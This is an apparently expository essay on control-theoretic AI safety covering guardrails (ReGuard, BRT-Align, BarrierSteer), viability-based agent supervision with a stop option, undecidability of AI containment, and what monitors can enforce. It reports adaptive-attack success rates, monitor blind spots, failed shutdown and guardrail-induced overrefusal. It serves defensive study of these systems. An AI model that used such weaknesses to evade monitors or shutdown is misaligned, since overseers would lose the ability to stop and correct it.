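Most guardrails for language models detect a problem and then block the output. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, blocking its output doesn't prevent the crash, because the car keeps moving. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, therefore trained a guardrail that also proposes a safe action (*From Refusal to Recovery*, 2025).

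Pandya and colleagues define failure by outcomes but let the guardrail read only text. The guardrail's *latent state* is an internal summary of what the agent has recently observed and done. The *latent safe set* contains the summaries from which some policy avoids failure forever, so it is a viability kernel of summaries instead of states of the world. One summary may fit several states of the world, and a cautious definition would then require all of them to be safe. For simplicity, Pandya and colleagues treat each summary as if it fitted only one state.

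As in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the safety value of a summary is the best achievable value of the smallest future margin. Pandya and colleagues estimated it with reinforcement learning in a simulator, starting from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. A language model normally scores each next token by how likely it is. After training, the scores instead estimate the safety margin the agent can still maintain if it chooses that token. A negative score means failure is unavoidable. The monitor checks the sign of these scores, and the fallback policy picks the highest-scoring token. To prevent gibberish, the program considers only tokens that were likely under the original model. Training took 66 to 150 hours per task on one graphics card.

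The basic training rule is

Q = (1 − γ)ℓ + γ min{ℓ, Q′},

where Q is the score of an action, ℓ is the margin just after it, Q′ is the best score at the next step, and γ is 0.99. The weight on the current margin helps training to converge, but it makes distant failures count for less. Suppose the margin stays at 1 until the system ends up 0.1 inside the failure set. The rule then gives a positive score to any action taken more than ten steps before the failure, even if nothing can prevent it. Even perfect training with this rule can therefore approve states outside the kernel.

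**Driving.** In the first setting, the agent steers a simulated car past two round obstacles. The car moves at constant speed, and every half second the agent chooses left, right or straight ahead. The agent receives a written description of the car's position and heading, the obstacles and the edges of the road. Here the training rule also rewards reaching the end of the track.

Pandya and colleagues compared their guardrail, ReGuard, with several other guardrails. "Privileged" receives the car's exact position and heading instead of text. The two "myopic" guardrails learn to pick actions that a judge approves one at a time. One judge is the privileged guardrail and the other is a language model. The GPT models had no training for the task.

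| Guardrail in full control of the car | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Myopic, privileged judge | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Myopic, language-model judge | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The two myopic guardrails differ only in the source of their labels, and the better labels nearly doubled the success rate. ReGuard performs almost as well as the privileged guardrail, although it receives only text. The GPT models date from 2024 and 2025, so their results are weak evidence of how current models would drive.

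ReGuard's monitor approved too many unsafe actions. It approved 99% of the actions after which its fallback could keep the car safe, but it also approved 44% of those after which the fallback failed.

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard as a filter that intervenes only when its monitor predicts failure. The same guardrail protected three driving agents of different sizes without retraining. The main baseline used the design of Llama Guard, an existing safety classifier, but was trained on driving data to predict whether the next step would cause a collision. The simulation stopped whenever this baseline raised an alarm. The baseline had the lowest failure rate because no crash can happen after the simulation stops, but no more cars reached the goal than without a guardrail.

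Adding a recovery policy to this baseline didn't help much, even though the myopic policy with the privileged judge, when it controlled the car throughout, drove almost as well as the privileged guardrail. The monitor looked only one step ahead, so by the time it raised an alarm, the car had often left the kernel and no recovery policy could keep it safe.

**Shopping.** In the second setting, a shopping cart must cost less than 50 dollars at checkout, and the agent can remove at most five items before then. The kernel contains the carts that can still meet the budget, which are those whose total would fall below 50 dollars if the agent used its remaining removals on the most expensive items.

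Suppose a cart holds five items at 15 dollars and five at 9, for a total of 120 dollars, and an agent can remove five items. Removing the five expensive items leaves 45 dollars. If the agent removes a 9-dollar item first, the lowest total it can reach with its four remaining removals is 51 dollars. Every removal lowers the total, but the first one has already made failure certain. In one run of the experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed in this way by leaving the more expensive items in the cart.

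ReGuard succeeded with 7 of 8 starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. Three Llama models, also without special training, succeeded with 4 or 5. With eight carts, a difference of two or three is weak evidence that the training helped.

**Advice to a driver.** In the third setting, the agent can only advise a driver, played by another language model, who decides how to steer. ReGuard gets the correct action from the privileged guardrail, so this experiment mainly tests whether ReGuard can phrase the advice persuasively.

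When ReGuard gave advice only at moments its monitor flagged as dangerous, the share of drives that reached the goal rose from 45% to 64%, and the failure rate fell from 55% to 25%. A second version of the driver followed advice only if it sounded urgent. Its success rate rose from 26% to 42%, but it still failed in 57% of drives, although ReGuard gave advice at 72% of the steps. Even with correct advice, the agent has little control authority over a driver who often ignores it.

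Pandya and colleagues state that they offer no formal guarantee of safety. Their method also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and the safety requirement is fixed during training.

### Steering the activations

Karnik and Bansal's method, BRT-Align, learns to predict from a language model's activations the lowest safety score that the text will reach if the model continues without intervention, always choosing the most likely token. If the predicted score is too low, BRT-Align tries small random changes to the activations and keeps the one with the best predicted score. Because the prediction leaves out later interventions, the method doesn't compute a viability kernel, which would also include states from which later steering could keep the text safe.

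BRT-Align was tested on five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, using prompts from the BeaverTails, RealToxicity and UltraSafety datasets. Without steering, 0.4% to 14% of the responses were offensive, depending on the model and dataset. When the models answered the prompts that led to these responses again, steered by the version of BRT-Align trained with reinforcement learning, 54% to 85% of the new responses were inoffensive. With SaP, an earlier method that encloses safe activations in a region with flat sides, 12% to 40% were inoffensive. The same classifier defined failure and scored the results, so these figures measure how often the responses satisfied that classifier.

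As a monitor on Llama2-7b, this version caught 98% of the unsafe responses but also flagged 25% of the safe ones. At most 14% of that model's responses were unsafe on any dataset, so most alarms would be false. The alarms came on average 7 to 10 tokens before the harmful text.

Responses took 0.8 to 2.4 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 to 2.7 for SaP. But coherence, which Karnik and Bansal measured by the similarity between prompt and response, was 4% to 24% lower than with SaP. In one example, steering replaced a disturbing question about a child with one about how it would feel to be in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm".

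Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, use control barrier functions instead. Their method, BarrierSteer, trains small neural networks b₁, …, b_K to be non-negative on activations from safe responses, while at least one must be negative on activations from unsafe ones. Every token of an unsafe response counts as unsafe, including harmless opening words. The method then combines the networks into one function,

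B = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁) + … + e^(−κb_K)),

where κ is a positive constant. B is never larger than the smallest bₖ, so B ≥ 0 implies that every constraint holds. When B is negative, a formula gives the smallest change to the activations that satisfies the barrier condition.

Tran and colleagues prove that this keeps the activations in the learned region, or brings them back towards it, under a local model of the dynamics. In that model, x' = u, so the controller directly chooses how every activation changes, without limits. This is like the system in the first section where each variable has its own input, which makes it trivial to keep the state in the box. In a real language model, the network computes the next activations from the next token and everything before it. Tran and colleagues assume that the simple model is accurate for one step, and their theorem doesn't extend to a whole response.

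The theorem also gives only a weak guarantee at the strength used in the main experiments. Outside the learned region, the condition requires the violation to shrink by only about 1% per token, so it could take about 69 tokens to halve. Evidence that the method works therefore has to come from the experiments alone.

Tran and colleagues used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and automated attacks designed to make a model comply with them. They trained on 320 harmful behaviours and tested on 80 others. The training data included all nine standard attacks but not the adaptive attack, which searches for weaknesses in the defended model. The table compares each model before and after steering. The last column shows the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

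| Model | Success of standard attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 74% → 74% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 64% → 63% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 21% → 21% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 25% → 13% |

The method almost eliminated harmful responses to familiar attacks. It also worked well against the adaptive attack on Llama2, but failed more than half the time on Gemma. Scores on a general-knowledge test barely changed, and the models' refusal rate for harmless requests rose by between 0.5 and 4 percentage points. Qwen's mathematics score roughly halved, and weaker steering didn't restore it.

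Stronger steering reduced the adaptive attack's success rate on Qwen to 3%, but Qwen then refused 77% of the harmless requests, and its general-knowledge score fell from 56% to 38%. At the standard strength, each correction took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 for SaP.

In another test on Qwen, Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers separately, one for each risk category. The share of harmful responses fell from 22.8% to an average of 4.7% with a single barrier and to 0.9% with all 14 combined. Developers could therefore add a barrier without retraining the others.

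### When a latent guarantee carries over

A proof that activations or summaries stay in a safe region does not by itself show that the world stays safe. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for such a guarantee to carry over to the real system. An encoder E turns the real state x into a shorter latent state z = E(x), and engineers design the controller for a simplified model of how z changes.

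The first condition is that a latent state belongs to the latent safe set only if no unsafe real state has the same encoding. Suppose a shopping agent with a real spending limit of 50 dollars sees the price of the goods but not the delivery fee, which can be up to 8 dollars. A displayed price of 45 dollars could then mean a total of 53, so the latent safe set includes only displayed prices up to 42 dollars. If the hidden fee had no upper limit, the latent safe set would be empty.

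The second condition limits the error of the simplified model. Let γ be a bound on the difference between the true rate of change of z and the rate that the model predicts, at *every* relevant real state. Let h be a barrier function for the latent model with α(h) = αh, and suppose that h changes by at most L times the distance between two latent states. Along the real trajectory, the barrier condition then weakens to

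dh/dt ≥ −αh − Lγ.

The right-hand side is zero at h = −Lγ/α, so h can't fall below that value. The real system stays safe if the latent states with h ≥ −Lγ/α form a non-empty compact set contained in the latent safe set. This condition leaves a margin of Lγ/α for the modelling error.

Lutkus and colleagues apply this to two vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The full state has six variables, and the latent state has three: the two coordinates of the vehicles' relative position and the heading of the controlled vehicle. With L = 1, γ = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so they design the controller to keep a distance of 5. In simulation, a disturbance that always pushed the vehicles together didn't bring them closer than 4.5.

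They chose this encoder by hand and could prove the bound on its error. For a cart balancing a pole, they learned the encoder from data and could only estimate the error from a sample of states, which they say doesn't rigorously verify the result.

The language-model experiments don't meet these conditions. Nobody has shown that harmful and harmless texts never share an encoding, and nobody has bounded the error of the simplified dynamics for every possible text. A low average error on test prompts isn't enough, because an attacker looks for the prompts where the error is large.

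### A kernel that contains the off switch

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) applies Aubin's viability theory to supervising AI agents. In its Agent Viability Framework, the state is a set of running statistics about an agent and the system that supervises it. Three constraints define the safe set: recent transactions and tool calls must not drift too far from a reference pattern, the system must not treat groups of customers too differently, and its adaptive settings must stay stable.

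These constraints measure changes in behaviour rather than harm, so one ruinous payment may barely affect statistics over 300 transactions. Marín and Chaudhary add separate checks for suspicious sequences, such as five transfers of 4,800 dollars to the same account.

If the state approaches the boundary, a controller can make the thresholds stricter but never looser, or it can stop the agent. Marín and Chaudhary prove that the viability kernel is never empty. Their short proof adds all stopped states to the safe set and always permits stopping, so the state stays in the enlarged set if the controller stops the agent at the boundary. They call the theorem deliberately weak, but it shows that the controller always has a permitted action.

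The kernel's relevance to safety depends on what happens after the system is stopped. For example, if the cart is at the centre of its track, moving at half the speed limit, and "stop" means switching off the motor, the cart rolls off the end two units of time later. If all states with the motor off count as viable, the kernel includes this cart and every other cart, whatever lies beyond the track.

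An AI agent can have momentum too. It may have moved half of a company's database to a new server, or used borrowed money to buy shares that somebody now has to manage. Stopping the agent doesn't undo any of this, and the attempt to stop it may fail, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September 2026.

The assumption is reasonable for some systems. If an agent only drafts letters that a person reads before sending, stopping it leaves the world as it was. In the shopping task, stopping would be safe if no purchase went through without the agent's approval, but not if checkout happened automatically at a deadline. Engineers therefore have to establish for each system that the stopped states are acceptable, that the agent can reach them in time, and that the stop command works.

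A stronger theorem would show that the controller can keep the agent within the original constraints without stopping it. Marín and Chaudhary suggest that this requires tightening to outpace the drift by a sufficient factor, just as a control input must overcome a disturbance. They haven't tested this condition. Tightening also immediately reduces the relative margin. If the drift measure is 0.3 and its threshold is 0.5, the margin is (0.5 − 0.3)/0.5 = 40%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 reduces the margin to zero before the agent's behaviour has changed. The controller relies on the stricter threshold to block more actions and so bring the behaviour back towards the reference pattern.

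The framework also estimates the time left before the state leaves the safe set. It averages the three margins, with weights of 0.5 for drift, 0.3 for fairness and 0.2 for stability, and fits a straight line to the last 50 values of that average. Marín and Chaudhary call the estimate conservative because it is an upper bound on the time to the first violation. But the violation can happen sooner than an upper bound suggests, so a warning based on this estimate may come too late.

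Suppose the margins for drift and stability stay at 0.8, while the fairness margin starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.01 with each operation. The agent violates the fairness constraint after 50 operations. But the average margin starts at 0.71 and falls by only 0.003 per operation, so the estimated time to violation is about 237 operations. The framework also checks each constraint separately, and with the default settings it would classify the state as near the boundary five operations before the violation. However, its rule for automatic tightening responds only to a low average, a short estimated time or an actual violation, so it would probably act only after the agent had broken the constraint.

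Marín and Chaudhary report no quantitative evaluation. They compare the framework with published lists of agent failures and work through two attack scenarios by hand. This shows which problems they designed it to catch, but not how often it would catch them or how many harmless actions it would block.

### Measured risk and proved invariance

Experiments like those on ReGuard, BRT-Align and BarrierSteer estimate how often a system fails under the conditions tested. Bajcsy and Fisac expect such statistical assurances to be the best available for learned systems in the foreseeable future, but warn that they leave room for rare events with dramatic consequences. Pandya and colleagues mention statistical methods that could attach a confidence bound to a guardrail after training, though such a bound would still be probabilistic.

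BarrierSteer also left standard attacks on Qwen with a 0.66% success rate, so at least one of 1,000 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed. Failure rates also depend on the type of attack, and Gemma's rose from 0% to 53% under the adaptive attack. The reduction in risk is useful, but none of these experiments establishes that a set is invariant.

Proofs are possible for simpler regions. Suppose a program handles all of an agent's payments. Let m be the number of dollars spent so far, starting at zero, and let the program approve a payment of p dollars only if p is positive and m + p ≤ 50. A rejected payment leaves m unchanged, and an approved one keeps it at or below 50, so the agent cannot spend more than 50 dollars. The proof holds for any agent, however capable or hostile, and needs no training data.

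This works only if every payment goes through the program and the program handles payments one at a time. If it checks two 30-dollar payments at the same time, it may approve both even if their 60-dollar total exceeds the limit. Engineers can inspect and test a few lines of code for such faults far more thoroughly than they can a language model.

The limit doesn't stop the agent from wasting the 50 dollars, but a learned guardrail can make that less likely. As long as the limit holds, the guardrail's mistakes can't cost more than 50 dollars in total.

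## What undecidability results say about staying safe

A few lines of code that enforce a spending limit are easy to check, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program even whether it ever stops. Some authors conclude from this that nobody can contain a sufficiently advanced AI. Their argument is harder to answer than the one from uncontrollability because it is about staying in the safe region rather than steering.

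### From halting to harm

The *halting problem* is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs for ever. If an algorithm H always answered correctly, someone could write a program Q that takes the code of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when it runs on its own code. Q then loops for ever if P would stop and stops if P would loop. When Q runs on its own code, it does the opposite of H's answer, so H is wrong about Q and no such algorithm exists. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no problem *undecidable* if no algorithm answers every case correctly.

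Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial property of what programs compute (one that some programs have and others don't) is undecidable.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the same reasoning to AI. They call a machine containable if some control strategy blocks its program R whenever R would harm humans, given the state of the world D, and lets it act otherwise. This requires a procedure Harm(R, D) that always answers correctly whether R will cause harm. They prove that there is no such procedure:

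1. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then executes a harmful instruction, HarmHumans().
2. T runs in isolation and can't hurt anybody, so HaltHarm causes harm exactly when T halts.
3. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T halts, for every T and I.
4. No algorithm can do that, so Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues connect this to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine can simulate any program on any input and that its language contains at least one instruction that harms humans.

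In the terms used so far, the state is the content of the program's memory, and the failure set contains the states in which HarmHumans() executes. A program is harmless if its trajectory never enters that set. The theorem is therefore about confinement, since it shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stays in the safe set. The argument does not involve steering the program anywhere, so it can't be answered by pointing out that safety requires less than controllability.

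### One algorithm for every program

The theorem rules out a single algorithm that handles every program, always gives an answer and never makes a mistake in either direction. Developers don't need most of these properties.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, argues that a problem can be undecidable in general and still be solvable in particular cases. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, and engineers have formally verified an operating system.

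Alfonseca and colleagues' own illustration now shows that a problem can be undecidable in general and still be solved for a limited set of cases. A *busy beaver* is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols of any machine of its size that halts. When they wrote, the five-state record-holder ran for 47,176,870 steps. People believed that about 40 other five-state machines would run forever, but had not proved it. In 2024 the online collaboration bbchallenge settled all the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, so the halting problem is now solved for every machine of this size.

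Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think it can't help with superintelligence, which would run general-purpose code and take in the state of the whole world. CSER replies that an AI doesn't have to execute arbitrary subroutines just because it could. A person with pencil and paper can also simulate any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to work out. This reply is logically sound but less reassuring in practice, since people now want AI agents that write and run their own code. For those agents, restricting what the code can affect is more promising than restricting which code runs.

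Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that the best case in practice is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. Haider cites this as a reason to manage risk instead of pursuing containment. But the theorem allows a checker that errs only by refusing harmless programs. If a checker approves a program only when somebody supplies a valid proof that it is harmless, it never approves a harmful one, as long as the proof describes the program and its surroundings correctly. A developer whose program is refused can write another.

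### Certificates and waiting

Platzer and Qian (2026) give a small example of such a proof in *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization*. A cart starts at x = 0 and must keep x between −2 and 2 forever. A program resets the cart's velocity v at least once every half unit of time. If x ≥ 1, it sets v = −1, and if x ≤ −1, it sets v = 1. Otherwise it may choose any velocity between −1 and 1.

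The certificate is the set where x and v both lie between −2 and 2. In one round the cart moves at most ½. If it starts the round between −1 and 1, it ends no further out than 1.5, and if it starts beyond 1 or −1, it moves inward. One round therefore never takes the state out of the set, and by induction neither does any number of rounds. The checker can verify this without running a simulation or using the program's rule for picking its velocity in the middle of the track. A proof by invariance avoids the simulation that Alfonseca and colleagues assume is required to decide whether a program is harmful.

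A violation is easier to establish than permanent safety. Simulating a harmful program will reveal the harm after finitely many steps, but no amount of simulation proves a program harmless, because harm might still occur on the next step.

This asymmetry also explains why certificates can't cover every harmless program. Suppose every harmless program had a certificate in some fixed format that a computer can check. One could then simulate any program step by step and, between steps, check the next candidate from a list of all possible certificates. Eventually either the harm or a valid certificate would turn up, which would decide harmlessness for every program. Since that is impossible, whatever the format, some harmless programs have no certificate in it. Valid certificates are still reliable, but failing to find one doesn't show that a program is dangerous.

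### Finite machines

Undecidability arises only in systems with unlimited memory. A deterministic machine with N possible states must repeat a state within N steps and then cycle through the same states forever, so if it hasn't failed by then, it never will. When a controller can choose inputs, the deletion algorithm used for the 25-state cart can determine whether any finite system can be kept safe.

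Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But a machine with a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 states, a number with over 300,000 digits. Checking a machine that size state by state would take a far larger computer, which would also need to be checked for safety. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, suggest that designers keep the number of cases nearer 2⁸⁰.

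*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives a related result for policies with finite, m-bit inputs. Any logical formula with m variables can be turned into a policy that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on all others. The policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is always true, so checking policies for perfect safety is at least as hard as checking whether formulas are always true. That problem is *coNP-complete*, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve it quickly for all formulas.

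Yao defends this focus on the worst case by arguing that a capable AI looks for situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to demand safety for the worst *input*, but not to consider the worst *policy*, since developers choose which policy to build and can pick one that is easy to check. For example, the 50-dollar spending limit allows a vast number of payment sequences, but its proof takes two lines.

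### Systems that tolerate small errors

For systems with continuous variables, researchers have made safety decidable by changing the question slightly. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) describes a procedure that returns either "safe" or "δ-unsafe", which means that some disturbance of the system's equations no larger than δ would make it fail. The user can make δ as small as they like.

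The two answers, "safe" and "δ-unsafe", can both be correct for the same system. A state that circles exactly on the edge of the unit disc never leaves it, but the procedure may report it as δ-unsafe for every δ. This overlap lets a computer use approximate arithmetic without determining whether a trajectory touches a boundary or narrowly misses it. *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) argues that little is lost, since a system that a tiny perturbation makes unsafe "can hardly be regarded as safe in practice".

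*Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) defines a sentence as robust if it is true or "comfortably" false, meaning that no small perturbation makes it true. For some systems, the sentence "the system can reach the failure set" is robust for the chosen δ. The two answers then no longer overlap, so the result is exact.

The result requires that the variables stay within stated bounds, that a computer can approximate the functions involved to any accuracy, and that the analysis cover only a limited period.

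Platzer and Qian extend these results in a way that helps with the last condition. They treat differential equations with polynomial right-hand sides, over a fixed finite time, with bounded sets described by polynomial inequalities. They call a system robustly safe if, from every point in the starting set or on its edge, it starts in the safe set and is strictly inside it at every later time. If a system is robustly safe, an algorithm finds a proof. For a given size of perturbation, another algorithm either proves robust safety or correctly reports that it fails under a perturbation of that size. Without robustness, an equally general result would also solve the bounded Skolem–Pisot problem, a hard question about when the solutions of linear differential equations reach zero.

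Their definition allows a system to start on the boundary of the safe set. For example, suppose x' = v and v' = 1, the system starts at x = v = 0, and the safe set is x ≥ 0. Then x = t²/2, so the system stays safe. Even a tiny constant error in x' can push x below zero immediately, so a stricter definition that required safety under such errors would reject this system. An error that starts at zero and grows no faster than t/4 can't push x below zero, because v = t grows faster.

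In the repeated cart program, a round can start at x = −2, on the edge of the certified set. Platzer and Qian's method can handle such a round, but methods that require a gap between the starting states and the failure set can't. With their method, a proof for half a unit of time also covers all later rounds. Someone still has to propose the certified set, and the method needs equations for the system, which nobody has for a language model with internet access.

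### What a monitor can enforce

Security engineers often use monitors instead of trying to predict what a program will do. A monitor watches a program step by step and stops it when the next step would break a policy. Applied to HaltHarm, a monitor lets T run indefinitely and stops the program only if it is about to execute HarmHumans(), so nobody has to find out whether T halts. The containment proof relies on this kind of confinement, since its second step assumes that T can't affect the outside world while it runs.

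Which policies a monitor can enforce depends on Lamport's distinction between safety and liveness, which Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made precise in 1985. A policy is a *safety property* if every execution that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. For example, a rule that a program must never send a message after reading a private file is a safety property, because nothing the program does after sending the message can undo the breach. A policy is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. A requirement that every request eventually be answered is a liveness property, because a pending request can still be answered later.

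In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A monitor has no information about what the program will do later, so it can reject an execution based only on the finite part it has seen. For the file policy, the monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it blocks messages in the second.

Some policies depend on more than one possible execution of a program. For example, whether a program leaks a secret number x through an output y depends on what y would have been if x had been different. A monitor can observe only the actual execution, so it can prevent leaks only by enforcing a stricter policy, such as a ban on all output after the program reads x.

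Some safety properties also cannot be enforced. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. The table combines their examples with Schneider's.

| Policy | Safety property | A monitor that can only stop the program can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| No message after reading a private file | yes | yes |
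| No login within three time units of a failure | yes | yes |
| Every request answered within three time units | yes | no |
| No user denied a resource for ever | no | no |
| No information flows from x to y | no | no |

In the third row, a clock tick causes the violation. The monitor can't stop time, and stopping the program at that point doesn't produce the answer. In control terms, an action that the monitor can only observe is a disturbance. A cart rolling towards the end of its track also fails just because time passes, so its safety filter needs a fallback policy that brakes.

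A monitor must also be able to decide whether the policy permits each proposed action. This is trivial in the containment proof because harm is a single labelled instruction, but real harm isn't labelled. If an agent asks to publish a program it has written, deciding whether that program will ever hurt anyone is the original undecidable problem.

The monitor can avoid this problem by enforcing a stricter policy that a computer can check. For example, it could allow the agent to publish only programs that come with a proof or that run under a monitor of their own. Schneider notes that a mechanism that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the weaker one, but may block acceptable behaviour; in the extreme case, it blocks everything.

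Finally, as with any safety filter, every relevant action has to pass through the monitor, and stopping the program must leave the world in an acceptable state. Computability theory doesn't settle whether a particular AI system meets these conditions.

### Building in a halt

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and propose building systems that are aligned by construction. Designers would start from a finite set of components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. Melo and colleagues also want every system to be guaranteed to halt.

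Their simplest design is a filter. A *judge function* evaluates the model's input and output, and if it rejects them, the system returns a harmless standard reply instead. Halting matters because the judge function can't evaluate an output that the model never produces. An ordinary neural network always halts, since it performs a fixed number of operations. An agent that calls a network in a loop may run forever, so the designers add a counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps.

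Melo and colleagues say that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned. Guaranteed halting isn't enough for decidability, though, unless the inputs are also limited. For example, a program could take a number n, simulate some program T for n steps, and give a harmful reply if T has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but whether it is ever harmful depends on whether T halts, which is undecidable. If inputs have at most L bits, there are finitely many to check, but their number roughly doubles with each extra bit.

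The filter avoids this problem because it judges only the current output. Most of the proposal's safety therefore comes from the filter, and halting contributes less. Halting is neither necessary for safety, since a monitored server can run forever without doing harm, nor sufficient, since an agent may publish a password in its first step and then halt. The difficult part is writing the judge, which Melo and colleagues assume already exists.

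They also suggest giving the AI a goal with a time penalty, such as

U = R(s) − αe^(βt),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and t is the running time. Eventually the penalty exceeds any possible reward, so an AI that pursues this goal has a reason to stop. But Melo and colleagues start from the problem that a trained AI may pursue a goal other than the specified one. In that case the penalty guarantees nothing, whereas a counter outside the AI's reach still works.

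### Do safe policies have zero volume?

Yao also argues that developers couldn't find a safe AI even if one existed. A neural network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and Yao claims that the set of weight values that make a network robustly safe has *Lebesgue measure* zero. Lebesgue measure extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. For example, a line has measure zero in a plane, and a point picked at random from a square has probability zero of landing on it.

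The proof uses a safety margin M(w), the smallest distance between any input and the boundary where the network's behaviour changes from safe to unsafe. A network counts as robustly safe if M(w) is at least ε. Yao argues that a small change to the weights can always bring the margin below ε, so no robustly safe network is surrounded only by other robustly safe networks. This may be true if the margin is exactly ε. But if it is 2ε, a small enough change leaves it above ε, because M is continuous, as Yao states in the proof. All the networks close enough to that one are then robustly safe too, and they fill a region with positive volume. The theorem could hold only if no network had a margin above ε.

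A network with two weights, w and b, illustrates this. Its output is wx + b, where the input x lies between 0 and 1, and an output is safe if it lies between −1 and 1. The output is safe for every input exactly when b and w + b both lie between −1 and 1. The pairs (w, b) that satisfy this condition form a parallelogram of area 4.

Exact requirements can produce a safe set of measure zero. If the output must be exactly 0, the only safe choice is the single point w = b = 0. But if outputs within 0.1 of zero are acceptable, the safe choices fill an area of 0.04. So even when the set of perfect policies has measure zero, the set of policies that are good enough can have positive measure.

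Yao argues the opposite, with a theorem stating that impossibility results for zero error carry over to every positive error. The proof requires every policy that meets a loose tolerance to also meet a tight one, but only the converse holds in general, since a looser tolerance admits more policies. The theorem also assumes that the original impossibility argument never uses the fact that the error is zero, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

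In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the 1% threshold. If such policies had measure zero, random sampling would almost certainly have found none. They were rare in this test, but finding one by random sampling would take fewer than 300 attempts on average.

In a further theorem, Yao claims that training, which changes the weights gradually and so traces a path through the space of possible networks, almost never reaches the safe set. The proof assumes that the safe set is thinner than measure zero requires, like a curve in three-dimensional space, and that typical paths miss such sets. But training doesn't follow a typical path, because it is directed at a target. Gradient descent on (w₁ − 3)² + (w₂ − 3)² heads for the point (3, 3) from every starting position and gets arbitrarily close to it, although a point has no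 area. The thinness of the target therefore doesn't matter if getting close is good enough.

Yao has a stronger argument in warning that safe policies can be a tiny share of all possible policies. There are 65,536 ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to every four-bit input, and if only one is safe, a random choice is almost certain to be unsafe. But the safe policy in Yao's example always outputs 0, which a programmer can write in one line.

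## Which arguments against AI control also rule out safety

Undecidability is one of many impossibility results that Yampolskiy cites as evidence that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Others come from control theory, philosophy, economics and cybersecurity. These results rule out different things, so they don't all have the same implications for safety.

Yampolskiy states the problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", which combines demands for safety, control and benefits. A proof that nobody can have all three at once would leave open which of them people have to give up. He also writes that losing control to an AI doesn't necessarily mean existential risk, only that people are no longer in charge.

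### Moving a system everywhere

In his section on control theory, Yampolskiy defines controllability as the ability to move a system around its "entire configuration space" with a control signal. He notes that even some fairly simple systems lack this property, and he counts such results as evidence against AI control. His principle is that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving an unsolvable sub-problem.

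The principle is sound, but the argument also needs the premise that keeping an AI safe requires the ability to move it around its entire configuration space. Safety doesn't generally require this, as the decaying variable in the first section showed. Yampolskiy would also have to show that whatever people can't influence in an AI drifts out of the safe set or pushes something else out.

This reply removes a piece of evidence against safety, but it gives no evidence that AI is safe. An AI that keeps improving itself may well be more like the growing variable than the decaying one.

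Elsewhere Yampolskiy sets an even stricter standard, writing that complete control over an intelligence would mean being able to set every relevant aspect of it. People could give it an IQ between 70 and 80 or between 160 and 170, remove its ability to drive or to remember faces, and choose any moral code or final goal for it. Employers mostly manage their staff without this power.

*Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), uses definitions that are closer to safety. Under these definitions, one system controls another if it can influence the other to achieve a desired *subset* of states, and safety means staying within that subset. The survey adds that control isn't sufficient for safety, because people often make unsafe choices themselves. A proof that nobody can reach every state doesn't rule out control or safety in these senses.

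### Exact regulation and exact prediction

Two more of Yampolskiy's arguments are about exact control. The first comes from Ashby, who pointed out that a thermostat detects cold weather only because the room has already cooled a little. If it kept the temperature perfectly constant, it would get no information about the weather and couldn't respond to it. A regulator that responds to its own errors can therefore never be perfect.

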